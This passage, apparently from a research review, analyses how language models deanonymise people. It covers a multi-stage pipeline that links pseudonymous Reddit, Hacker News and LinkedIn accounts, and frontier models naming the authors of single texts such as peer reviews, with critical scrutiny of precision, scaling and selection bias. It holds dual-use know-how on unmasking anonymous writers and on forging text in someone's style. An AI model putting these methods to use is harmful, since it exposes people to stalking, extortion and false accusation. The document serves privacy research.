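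The second stage is Search. Another model turns each list of traits into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The embedding of "coeliac" is therefore close to that of "gluten-free baking", although they share no words. The program compares the old account's embedding with each of the 10,000 others and keeps the closest fifteen. This takes seconds, whereas having an LLM read all 10,000 profiles for every query would be slow and expensive. The teacher's new account ranks sixth, behind a music teacher in Nottingham and several Sheffield runners.

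In the third stage, Reason, an LLM compares the old account's traits with those of the fifteen candidates and picks the best match. The five nearest candidates each share a job or a hobby with the teacher, but only the sixth combines Sheffield, teaching, greyhounds and a gluten-free diet. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) divides the work in the same way to find a text's author among tens of thousands. A fast model draws up a shortlist, and a slower one compares the query with each text on it.

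The teacher's match is right, but in this version of the system the model always picks one of the fifteen accounts, even when the right one isn't among them. The last stage, Calibrate, is for deciding which matches to trust. In the simplest version of this stage, a model gives every match a confidence score and the attacker discards those below some threshold.

### Ranking matches by tournament

The closeness of two accounts' embeddings is a poor measure of confidence that they belong to the same person. Lermen and colleagues took 5,000 queries that had a true match in the pool and 5,000 that had none, and ranked them by closeness to the nearest candidate. The ranking was barely better than random at separating the two groups. One likely reason is that profiles with few distinctive details have similar embeddings. Two accounts that reveal only that their owner is a man who has a dog and supports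 Liverpool will have nearly identical embeddings, even though thousands of people fit that description.

For their largest Reddit test, the researchers ranked the matches with a tournament instead. A model compares two proposed matches and judges which is more plausible. The teacher's match, for example, would easily beat the one between the two Liverpool supporters. Each match has a rating that rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and in every round the model compares it with another that has a similar rating. The ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that match *i* beats match *j* is 1/(1 + e^(r_j − r_i)), where r_i and r_j are their ratings. Matches with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives the stronger match an 88% chance.

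Fifteen rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, or about 37,500 in total, produced a ranking of roughly 5,000 matches. Comparing every pair of matches would have taken about 12.5 million. An attacker can accept matches from the top down, but can't tell from the ranking where precision drops below 90%. The researchers could find that point because they knew the right answers, while an attacker would first have to run the system on people whose accounts they already knew.

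A tournament needs many matches. Someone trying to identify one particular person, such as a stalker, has only one match to judge and would have to rely on a confidence score instead. An extortionist with thousands of possible victims could use either method.

The tournament may not be the better choice even in bulk. When Lermen and colleagues tested it on film fans, it reached 3.6% recall at 90% precision, against 8.7% for confidence scores. The scores had an advantage, because they came from GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, while the much smaller GPT-5-mini judged the tournament. In the largest Reddit test, they compared the tournament only with embedding similarity, so a strong model's confidence scores might have done as well there.

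### The older method on free text

To measure what LLMs added, Lermen and colleagues adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings. For the LinkedIn test, they recorded which of 332 professional attributes each person had, such as a programming language, a city or an employer. The similarity of two people is the total weight of the attributes they share divided by the total weight of the attributes that either has. An attribute that *c* people have gets a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so one that 20 people have counts about three times as much as one that 20,000 have.

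Forum comments are free text, so Lermen and colleagues had to use an LLM to extract the attributes even for the "older" method. A fixed list of attributes also misses whatever its makers didn't think of, such as greyhounds. On a site full of programmers, the remaining attributes are often common, so many candidates get similar scores. The method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the LinkedIn profiles. Requiring a large enough lead over the second-best candidate to reach 90% precision removed nearly all of these correct matches.

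The researchers give an invented example with film reviews. The query account rates a film 7 out of 10 and loves one actor's rooftop fight. Candidate A gives it 8 and praises the visuals. Candidate B gives it 6 and praises the same actor in the same scene. Both ratings are equally close to the query account's, but anyone who reads the reviews will choose B.

### LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts

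For the first test, Lermen and colleagues collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from a Hacker News account. They removed direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts and asked the system to find each person's account among about 89,000 active ones, which always included the right one. The system kept the 100 nearest candidates for each profile. A cheaper model picked one or abstained, and GPT-5.2 then checked any match and gave it a confidence score.

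At 99% precision, the older method found 0.1% of the accounts, which is one person. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, and search with reasoning found 45.1%, or about 445 people. The gap was narrower at 90% precision, where search alone found 26.3% and search with reasoning found 54.2%. Embeddings can evidently find many of the right accounts but are poor at separating certain matches from doubtful ones, and the models' reasoning helps most with that step. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made no real difference at 90% precision, but it raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%.

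Lermen and colleagues also report a recall of 33.0% for what appears to be the same measurement, and they don't explain the difference. Recall at 99% precision is unstable in a test of this size, because 450 answers allow only four or five mistakes. One more wrong match with a high confidence score can force a higher threshold, which can remove dozens of correct matches. Between a third and a half is a safer summary than 45.1%.

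### Film fans on Reddit

The second test is closer to the Netflix attack. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 both in r/movies, the largest film forum, and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as r/horror. They treated each user's posts in r/movies as one account and those in the smaller forums as another. An LLM reduced the posts to film reviews, each with a title, a date and a rating that it usually had to estimate from the tone. The system received no other information about the users.

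It matched 8.5% of them at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. The older method, using the same reviews, matched none of them at 99%. The system had little information to work with, because users had mentioned an average of only 2.5 films on both sides, and almost half had mentioned just one.

Recall rose steeply with the number of shared films. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for users with one shared film, 8.4% for those with two to four, 23.2% for those with five to nine and 48.1% for those with ten or more. People who post a lot therefore face a much higher risk. But only 241 users had ten or more shared films, while more than 8,000 had four or fewer, so the larger group made up over half of the roughly 830 people the system found.

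The system could use only what these users had said about films. A forum account that also mentions a job and a city reveals much more, which probably explains why recall was far higher in the other two tests.

### Reddit histories a year apart

The third test resembles the invented teacher's case. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, leaving out the year in between so that the two parts would not discuss the same news or the same house move. They used each earlier part as a query against a pool of the 5,000 later parts and 5,000 more from other people. Everybody had been active for at least three years and had at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. The researchers tuned the system on a separate set of users.

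The researchers dropped 83 users because the model refused to summarise their comments, citing inappropriate content. That is a small number, but these may be the accounts an extortionist would most want to identify.

At 90% precision, search alone found 38.3% of the users, choosing from a shortlist of fifteen raised this to 47.8%, and the tournament raised it to 67.3%. At 99% precision, the figures were 16.0%, 20.3% and 38.4%. Lermen and colleagues describe the 38.4% as a third of all users. The older method, which compared the forums people had posted in, found 0.4% at 90% precision and 0.2% at 99%.

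The shortlist limits how many accounts the later stages can match. The right account was among the nearest fifteen for about 80% of the queries, so the system could not correctly match the other 20%. A recall of 67.3% is therefore about five-sixths of the maximum, and a longer shortlist might help more than a better model.

The paper's best-known result is a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision, which the abstract reports without naming the test. Recall on this test was 67.3%, which rounds to 67%. The LinkedIn test reached 68.3%, but only after the researchers had cut the pool from 89,000 accounts to 1,000. With the full pool, it reached about 55%. Lermen and colleagues' abstract for the conference version omits the 68%.

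### Stronger methods without LLMs

The same abstract compares the 68% with "near 0%" for the best method without LLMs, but that was only the best of the methods the researchers tested, and stronger ones existed. Andrews and Bishop (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, trained a neural network to give similar embeddings to batches of posts from the same Reddit account. They then used it to match 25,000 users, each represented by 16 posts, to the right accounts among 111,396, also represented by 16 posts each. The network ranked the right account first for 44% of the users, compared with about 5% for simple word matching.

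In *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021) trained a similar network on 300 million comments by a million users. In the same test, its top eight candidates included the right account for 76.5% of queries, up from 65% for the 2019 network.

None of these figures is a recall at a fixed precision, because the networks always produced a ranking and never abstained. The test was also easier in one respect, because both batches of posts came from the same month, when people were often still discussing the same things in the same forums. The 2019 network used the forum and time of each post as well as the text, and with text alone it ranked the right account first only 15% of the time. Still, these results make it likely that the LLM system's advantage on Reddit is a good deal smaller than the abstract suggests. Nobody can tell how much smaller without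 running the methods on the same data.

The LLM system's advantage is more convincing when the accounts are on different sites. A LinkedIn page lacks the forums and posting times that a network trained on Reddit behaviour uses. When Andrews and Bishop adapted their text-only network to Wikipedia, it could tell whether two accounts had the same author 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The LLM system needs no training on either site, and anyone who can use commercial models can assemble it.

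### Larger pools

Real platforms have far more than 10,000 accounts, and a larger pool contains more people who resemble the right one. Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes and extrapolated the trend to sizes they couldn't test. The table gives recall at 90% precision.

| Accounts in the pool | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
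| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

The 45.1% figure for a million accounts is unrelated to the measured recall at 99% precision with 89,000 accounts, which is also 45.1%.

The full system's recall falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the pool size. The fitted line is recall = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*), where *N* is the number of accounts and recall is in per cent. Making the pool ten times larger therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points, whether it grows from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 100,000 to a million. One way to understand this is that each person has a pool size at which a convincing double first appears. For somebody with ordinary traits it may be 500 accounts, and for the cornet-playing coeliac with greyhounds it may be five million. If these sizes are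 spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the pool will hide about the same share of people.

The test on Reddit histories showed a similar trend. Extrapolating it from 10,000 accounts to a million gives a recall of about 35% at 90% precision, though Lermen and colleagues say this estimate needs large margins of error. In a summary for general readers, they wrote more boldly that, with enough computing power, the methods "would already scale to entire platforms".

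Extrapolations of this kind have a poor record. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) collected 476 curves showing how the accuracy of identification methods falls as the pool of people grows. They found that simple fits, including the logarithmic one, can be badly wrong in either direction. In one of their examples, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. Extending a straight line through those points on a logarithmic scale gives 61% for a pool of 10,000, but their model predicts about 21%.

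Rocher and colleagues' model did better than the simple fits, but its predictions were still typically off by 18 percentage points when they used it to estimate the accuracy of machine-learning methods in pools a hundred times larger. The 35% figure for Reddit depends on an extrapolation of that size. The LinkedIn figure for a million accounts requires only an elevenfold extrapolation, for which the model's typical error was about 10 points. These errors are only a rough guide, because they are for accuracy when a system always answers, not for recall at 90% precision.

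How fast accuracy falls depends on the method. Rocher and colleagues estimate that a face-recognition program could pick the right person out of the whole world's population from one photograph 62% of the time. They estimate that a program that recognised authors by their writing would lose accuracy quickly once there were more than 100 to 1,000 of them. The LLM system still found more than half of the people among 89,000 accounts, well beyond that range. Its recall also showed no sign of falling faster at the end of the measured range: it lost 4.2 points between 10,000 and 30,000 accounts and 3.8 between 30,000 and 89,000. Search alone lost 5.2 points and then 8.5, so the line extrapolated from its results may be too optimistic.

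As the number of people grows, some other identification attacks lose accuracy just as slowly. *Expanding the attack surface*, a study of location and grocery-shopping records, found that accuracy followed a smooth curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of people. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026), which measures how long a list of candidates must be to reliably contain a post's author, is less alarming. The lists remained long even when the attacker had ten other posts by each candidate. But that attacker ranked candidates mainly by the words they used, sometimes with an LLM adding clues, and started from a single post instead of hundreds of comments. It also lacked the reasoning stage that made the largest difference in the LinkedIn test.

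Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and processed data to avoid helping attackers, so other researchers would have to rebuild the tests to check the results. The models they tested date from late 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, since more reasoning raised recall in both tests where the researchers varied the amount of reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 can already name the account behind 31% of Reddit comments from the comment alone, with no candidate pool, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

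## Naming an author from a single text

The strongest models can now sometimes name the author of a text using only what they learned in training, without searching the web or matching the text against other accounts. They rely partly on writing style, which researchers were studying long before LLMs existed.

### Stylometry

Stylometry means identifying authors by their writing habits. Arvind Narayanan's blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) gives the example of "since" and "because", near-synonyms that people use in different proportions. Comparing the two typically yields less than one bit of information, so it narrows the field by less than half. Singling out one writer among 100,000 takes almost 17 bits, so a program has to combine many such markers.

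Modern authorship attribution began in the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace worked out who had written the disputed Federalist papers, essays in support of the US Constitution. According to a survey by Stamatatos (2009), early studies usually had only two or three candidate authors and did not control for topic. A program that seemed to distinguish two authors may therefore have been detecting differences in their subjects.

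Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised the number of candidates to 100,000 blogs. They removed a few posts, typically three, from a blog and treated them as anonymous. Their program reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of words in capitals. The only individual words it counted were function words like "the" and "of", which reveal little about the topic. It then learned what distinguished each blog and ranked all the blogs by how likely they were to be the source of the removed posts.

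The program ranked the right blog first 20% of the time and in the top twenty 35% of the time. When it could abstain, its precision rose from 20% to over 80%, and it still correctly named about 10% of the authors.

People who hide their names often write about something other than their usual subject. To test this case, Narayanan's team found about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair listed on one person's Google profile, and used one blog to look for the other. The first guess was right only about 12% of the time, which is the better guide to how well the method would work on pseudonymous accounts.

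### One text and one question

Stylometry needs a list of candidates and samples of their writing. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the author of unpublished text, some of it from high school. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that 150-word snippets were enough, and that its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. The book is weak evidence because the model may have seen the passage in training. The model failed with people who had published nothing under their real names. *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model recognised one blogger from a long extract but not from much shorter ones.

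Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave a model one text and asked who had written it. The model had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. It had to return a name (or a username for Reddit), its reasons and a confidence level. The researchers also withheld account information, because in an early run Anthropic's coding tool had quoted the account holder's email address when it correctly named them as the author of a text. Anyone who tests a model on their own writing could be misled in the same way.

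A model may name an author correctly only because it has already seen the text next to the author's name, so Desai and colleagues used 18,677 texts that were either private or very recent. Of these, 15,136 were peer reviews that 3,342 people had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and none had ever been public. One of the researchers, who had been the conference's programme co-chair, ran this part of the study alone, with ethics approval, so his colleagues never saw the reviews. Six researchers contributed another 398 reviews that they had written themselves.

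The remaining texts are public, but they appeared after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so they can't have been in its training data. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November. Its knowledge cutoff is in June, but the later stages of training can include newer text, so the private reviews are the cleaner test for that model.

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author. For scientific papers, any co-author counted.

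| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Researchers' own reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers on language technology (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Fiction (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
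| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Signed journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The ICML scoring accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scores 50.2%. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did worst on the journal reviews. This is partly because AI wrote about half of those reviews, according to a commercial detector, and the models named almost none of the reviewers who submitted them. Fable 5.2 scored 39% on the other half.

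DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, did badly on everything. Other open-weight models may do better, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash named some of Wen and Li's interviewees without searching, though many of those people were prominent.

Longer texts were easier. Fable 5.2 named the authors of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

Refusals hardly affected the scores. Fable 5.2 gave no answer to 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, but in Anthropic's coding tool it gave no answer to 323. When Desai and colleagues looked at a sample of refusals, the most common reason was the harm of naming the wrong person.

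### Results on Reddit

All the Reddit comments were at least 200 words long. Identifying the username behind a comment would let someone trace an unsigned text or a comment from a throwaway account to the writer's main account, though it does not reveal who the person is.

Fable 5.2's accuracy varied widely between forums. It named the writer of 79% of comments in r/cpp, a forum about the programming language C++, and 50% in r/ProgrammingLanguages, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because they want their models to write good code. Some of the variation is probably chance, since the 32 forums supplied an average of only 39 comments each.

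Accuracy also rose with how much the person had posted in the same forum over the previous year. It was 2% for people with no posts, 13% for those with up to 50, 54% for those with 201 to 500, and 69% for those with more than 500. The most active users also contributed more comments to the test, which raised the overall figure. Averaged over users instead of comments, accuracy was 24%.

The model was recognising people in a forum where most of them already posted, which is the best case for an attacker. If Narayanan's results with pairs of blogs are a guide, it would do worse on an unsigned text about an unrelated subject.

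### Familiarity

Desai and colleagues think that the models recognise people whose writing they saw often in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. They can't check this directly because the companies don't publish their training text, so they gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3.

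This rating predicted success very well. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it had rated 0 and 76% of those it had rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 56% of the stories by writers it had rated 1.5 or higher, but the author of only one of the other 135. On Reddit, a randomly chosen account that Opus 5.5 identified had an 89% chance of having been rated more familiar than a randomly chosen account it did not identify, and a 78% chance of having been more active.

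Among Reddit users who posted about equally often, Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the rest, so posting frequency alone does not explain why it identified familiar users more often. One model's familiarity ratings also predicted which people another model identified, as one would expect if the models were trained on much the same public text.

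Opus 5.5 can also write like some of the people it recognises. Desai and colleagues gave it the usernames and forums of 565 Reddit users and asked for two comments in the style of each. They then asked the same model who had written them. It named the intended user at least once for 74 of the 166 users whom it had rated as familiar and had also identified from their real comments. It never did so for the 149 users whom it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. This suggests that the model has learned a profile of some writers and can use it both to recognise and to imitate them. Somebody could therefore forge a text that a model would attribute to an innocent person, although nobody tested whether a different model or a human reader would be fooled.

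More reasoning improved accuracy most for writers who were slightly familiar to the model. The researchers tested three models on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts at several levels of reasoning effort. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as very familiar, its accuracy was about 90% at every level. For those it rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest level to 38% at the highest. Only 19 accounts were in this group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the other two models also gained most on accounts that were slightly familiar to them. For unfamiliar accounts, Fable 5.2's accuracy was zero at every level except the highest, where it was 8%.

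Other researchers have found the same pattern with factual questions, where reasoning helps a model recall rare facts more than well-known ones. Fable 5.2 scored 31% on Reddit at its second-highest reasoning level, so it could probably score higher.

### How far to trust the answers

Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers on the public texts, and 87% of those answers were right. An attacker who kept only these answers would correctly attribute about 22% of the texts, compared with 27% if they accepted every answer. About nine of all its answers (0.3%) named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

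A 25% confidence threshold is stricter than it sounds for the Claude models, because they understate their confidence. Fable 5.2's average confidence was 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. By contrast, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. At the 25% threshold, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right only a little over half the time.

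Asking the same question several times is another possible check, but a weaker one. Desai and colleagues ran the Reddit test five times with Fable 5.2, which gave an answer in every run for 1,240 comments. For 404 of these, it gave the same username all five times. That username was right for 310 comments (77%) and wrong for 94.

### Style or content

Narayanan's program ignored what a text was about, but an LLM can use both the subject and the style. In one case, Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of a signed review in *Nature Sustainability*. According to its explanation, the reviewer's argument about economic growth and wellbeing narrowed the field to a few specialists, and the British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing then ruled out most of them. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so this is only weak evidence that it used both kinds of clue.

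Desai and colleagues also tested how often a model could identify a paper's author from its topic alone. They took 34 recent papers that the detector had labelled as human-written and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on each problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who had written the paper, it succeeded 76% of the time. Topic therefore explains much of the success in naming papers' authors.

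Topic explains very little of the success with journal reviews. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28% from the review itself. But a review contains opinions and favourite references as well as a style. Some reviewers cite their own work, and Fable 5.2 named 80% of these, compared with 17% of the rest. Such reviews are rare, though, and about three-quarters of its correct answers came from reviews without a self-citation.

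Content seems to matter more than layout or format. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when it mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning in its explanation, and less often when it mentioned the structure of the review. Paraphrasing, which changes style more than content, lowers accuracy without eliminating it. None of these tests isolates style as the 2012 study did, so they don't measure how well an LLM could identify authors from style alone.

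In double-blind review, neither authors nor reviewers know each other's names. For *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two older open-weight models only the title and abstract of a paper, which removed most of the evidence of writing style. The models had to rank five possible authors. One was the paper's last author, and the other four worked on similar topics.

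Given a paper and five possible authors, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the right person first 42% of the time and Llama 3 70B 40%, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers, judging five papers each, scored 11%. Gloire and Mitra emphasise the nearly fourfold gap between the models and the researchers, but the researchers did worse than chance, so something probably misled them. When the other four names came from unrelated fields, Qwen's score rose to 69%, which shows how much it relied on matching topics to people.

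Gloire and Mitra needed the list of five names because in early trials, when the models could name anybody, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Fable 5.2 can name authors without a list, but it is more accurate with one. When Desai and colleagues gave it the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The maximum possible with the list was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off it.

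Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, quotes Piper's prediction that anonymous peer review will not hold up, because so few people could have reviewed any given article. One reader replied that reviewers in philosophy can already find out who wrote most papers and often choose not to. That is less reassuring for reviewers than for authors, because an author whose paper was rejected has a stronger motive to identify the reviewer.

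Piper's example is an anonymous review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their companies. Most employees have published too little for a model to identify them by their writing, but an employer has a short list of former employees and may still have years of their emails. With so few candidates and so many samples, even older stylometric methods might identify the reviewer.

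## How far the test results apply to real accounts

Researchers can only score an identification if they know the right answer, so most of the people in these tests had never hidden who they were. This creates selection bias, because the people tested differ systematically from those the researchers want to draw conclusions about.

### People who were not hiding

Lermen and colleagues tested their web-searching agent on two small groups of Reddit users who had made their identities public. The 25 academics had usernames that revealed their real names, and the 36 job-seekers had posted their LinkedIn pages to get comments on their CVs. The agent still failed to identify about half of the academics and three-quarters of the job-seekers. The researchers suggest that the job-seekers were harder to find because many of them discussed software in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects.

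Splitting one person's posts into two artificial accounts avoids this bias but introduces others. The two halves are alike, whereas someone who opens a second account to keep a secret will probably avoid the subjects of the first. In the film test, the researchers also excluded anyone who had not mentioned at least one film in each half, because the method could not have matched them. The 8.5% recall is therefore higher than it would be for film fans in general.

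The Reddit users in the single-text test had not linked their accounts to anything, which makes this one of the least selective results. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. But the test covers only people who write long comments in 32 chosen forums. The researchers also left out comments with sensitive disclosures, which are the ones an extortionist would look for.

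### Real interviews

The 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published are a better guide to ordinary professionals, because nobody had to tell their story in public to be included. Wen and Li ran an agent over all of them, using OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini model. The agent gave a confident answer for 124 interviews. In 60 of these it had only found the Anthropic dataset, in three it named a business, and in the other 61 it named a person. A second run on the 60 produced 11 more names.

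Wen and Li then ran the agent up to four times on each of these 72 interviews. They kept a match only if at least three runs gave the same person and at least two of those answers were confident. Forty-two matches met both conditions. One more came from a separate method that searched for published works resembling those described in the interviews. The total of 43 is 3.4% of all the interviews.

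Thirty of the 72 names given confidently failed this check, and some of those that passed may also be wrong, because a model can repeat a mistake. In the Reddit test, nearly a quarter of the usernames that Fable 5.2 gave all five times were wrong.

The match rate also depends on which interviews are counted. Li's six matches are 25% of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, but only 5% of the 125 interviews with scientists. The nine matches that Lermen's team accepted are 27% of the 33 interviews they tried and 7% of the 125.

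The 3.4% is far below the scores in AgentDoxx, which used invented interviews based on people who had publicised themselves. In that test, the older GPT-5 Mini confidently and correctly named between 11% and 30% of the interviewees, depending on how much it reasoned. The gap is in the direction one would expect from selection bias, but it is not a clean measure of that bias, because the models differ and the 43 matches had to pass a stricter check. Wen and Li also warn against reading the AgentDoxx scores as an estimate for the whole population. Stronger models would probably find more of the real participants.

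### Accounts with no match

In all the main matching results, every account had a true match in the candidate pool. Lermen and colleagues call this the best case for the attacker. In practice, if an extortionist takes a list of wealthy people and searches one forum for their accounts, most of those people will have no account there.

The effect on precision depends on the base rate, written π, and on three other rates:

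Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people without a match for whom the system names somebody.

Suppose a very careful system has a true positive rate of 45% and both error rates are 0.5%. These figures are invented. The table shows what happens if an attacker runs this system on 100,000 accounts.

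| Accounts with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| One in ten | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| One in a hundred | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| One in a thousand | 45 | 500 | 8% |

The system gives 500 wrong names in each case, but the number of correct names keeps falling. An attacker usually won't know the base rate and so can't tell what confidence threshold to set.

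If the system finds fewer people in other settings, its guesses are less likely to be right, even if its rate of wrong guesses stays the same. Lermen and colleagues argue that selection bias inflates recall but not the rate of wrong guesses, since they see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker would guess wrongly more often about an average profile than about the ones they tested. Their conclusion that any guess the system makes is likely to be right in other settings too doesn't follow, because precision also depends on recall. If the system in the table found only 5% of people who were careful about what they posted, its precision with one match in ten accounts would be 50% instead of 90%. In AgentDoxx, the agents found far more of the professors than of the actors, and 90% of the confident names were right for professors but only 48% for actors.

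### One match in ten thousand

Lermen and colleagues nevertheless calculate that their method keeps a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one query in 10,000 has a match. They based this on a test of 5,000 queries with a match and 5,000 without, using the version of the system that has no tournament. They measured the three rates in that test, then put ever smaller base rates into the formula.

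The following calculation, which is not in the paper, also uses the formula to check the claim. Out of a million queries, 100 would have a match, and at 9% recall the system would find nine of them. For 90% precision, it could name a wrong person for only one of the other 999,900 queries, an error rate of about one in a million.

A test with 5,000 unmatched queries can't measure a rate that low. A single error among them would have made 90% precision impossible at this base rate, so the claim must rest on a confidence threshold at which the test produced no errors. With an error rate of zero, the calculated precision no longer depends on the base rate, which explains why the reported recall stops falling at about 9% however rare matches become.

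But with no errors in 5,000 queries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.06% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/5000)). At that rate, the million queries would produce about 600 wrong names along with the nine right ones, a precision of 1.5%. An error rate of one in 5,000 would give a precision of about 4%, and more than a third of tests this size would show no errors at that rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the researchers would need about three million unmatched queries without an error.

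The true precision could be much higher than 1.5%, but the test can't show that it is. At the upper bound, the data support 90% precision with 9% recall only if at least 6% of queries have a match. Lermen and colleagues say their results have "high variance" at low base rates, but they still present this result as evidence that the method works "in hard real-world settings".

### What the models already knew

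A test is contaminated if the model's training data included some or all of the answers. The people in the LinkedIn test had published the link between their two profiles themselves. Lermen and colleagues removed it from the text they gave the system, but a model may still have memorised it in training. They suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn, though they cannot check this.

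Lermen's team point out that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain. This is weaker evidence than it seemed, because Desai and colleagues later found that extra reasoning also helps a model identify people it half remembers. Lermen's team also argue that memorisation doesn't make the threat smaller, since the accounts an attacker would target are on the same platforms. That is true of users' posts, which a model may well have read, but the model can't have memorised a pseudonymous user's real name if nobody ever published the connection.

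Contamination probably matters less in the test on Reddit histories a year apart, where the model compared lists of traits without usernames. It matters more in AgentDoxx, where the interviews were new but the interviewees had introduced themselves on Reddit. Wen and Li could keep those introductions out of the search results but not out of the models' training data, which may partly explain why some models could name interviewees without searching.

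Desai and colleagues avoided the problem by using private conference reviews. But the model's success depended on how familiar it was with the reviewer, so the results are weak evidence about people who have published almost nothing.

### Anonymised court rulings

Court rulings are closer to what an extortionist would want, because they describe the crimes and disputes of people whose names the court has removed. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested language models on 7,673 rulings from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The court checked the models' answers, because only it knew who the people were.

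Only two small models with specialised training identified anyone, and both found the same person. The larger models gave no credible guesses. The researchers tried GPT-4 only on the 50 rulings where other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it kept replying that the person was not in the text, so it may have been declining to guess.

GPT-4 did much better on Wikipedia biographies with the names masked. In 71% of cases, at least one of its five guesses contained part of the right name, so "Max Orwell" would count as a match for "George Orwell". People with long Wikipedia pages are much more likely to appear in training text than the parties to a Swiss lawsuit.

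In a further test, the researchers used seven rulings that they had matched to newspaper coverage by hand. No model could name the people from memory. When a program searched about 1,700 news articles for relevant passages and gave these to GPT-4 with a summary of the ruling, the model identified five of the seven, though it gave only one full name. The result doesn't show how often this would work on rulings in general, because the researchers had picked cases they knew were identifiable and had collected the right articles themselves. It does suggest that the models of 2023 were limited more by missing evidence than by their ability to interpret it. Wen and Li found the same limitation in 2026.

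*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites the Swiss study as evidence that the current risk is low for well-anonymised rulings. That was a fair summary for models without search. But Nyffenegger and colleagues had themselves warned that the risk would grow as models gained search and other tools, and they urged courts to repeat such tests regularly before publishing rulings.

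### People who are wrongly named

AgentDoxx showed that an agent that misses the right person usually names someone else. That person is likely to resemble the real author in some way, perhaps by having the same job in the same city, which makes the accusation more believable.

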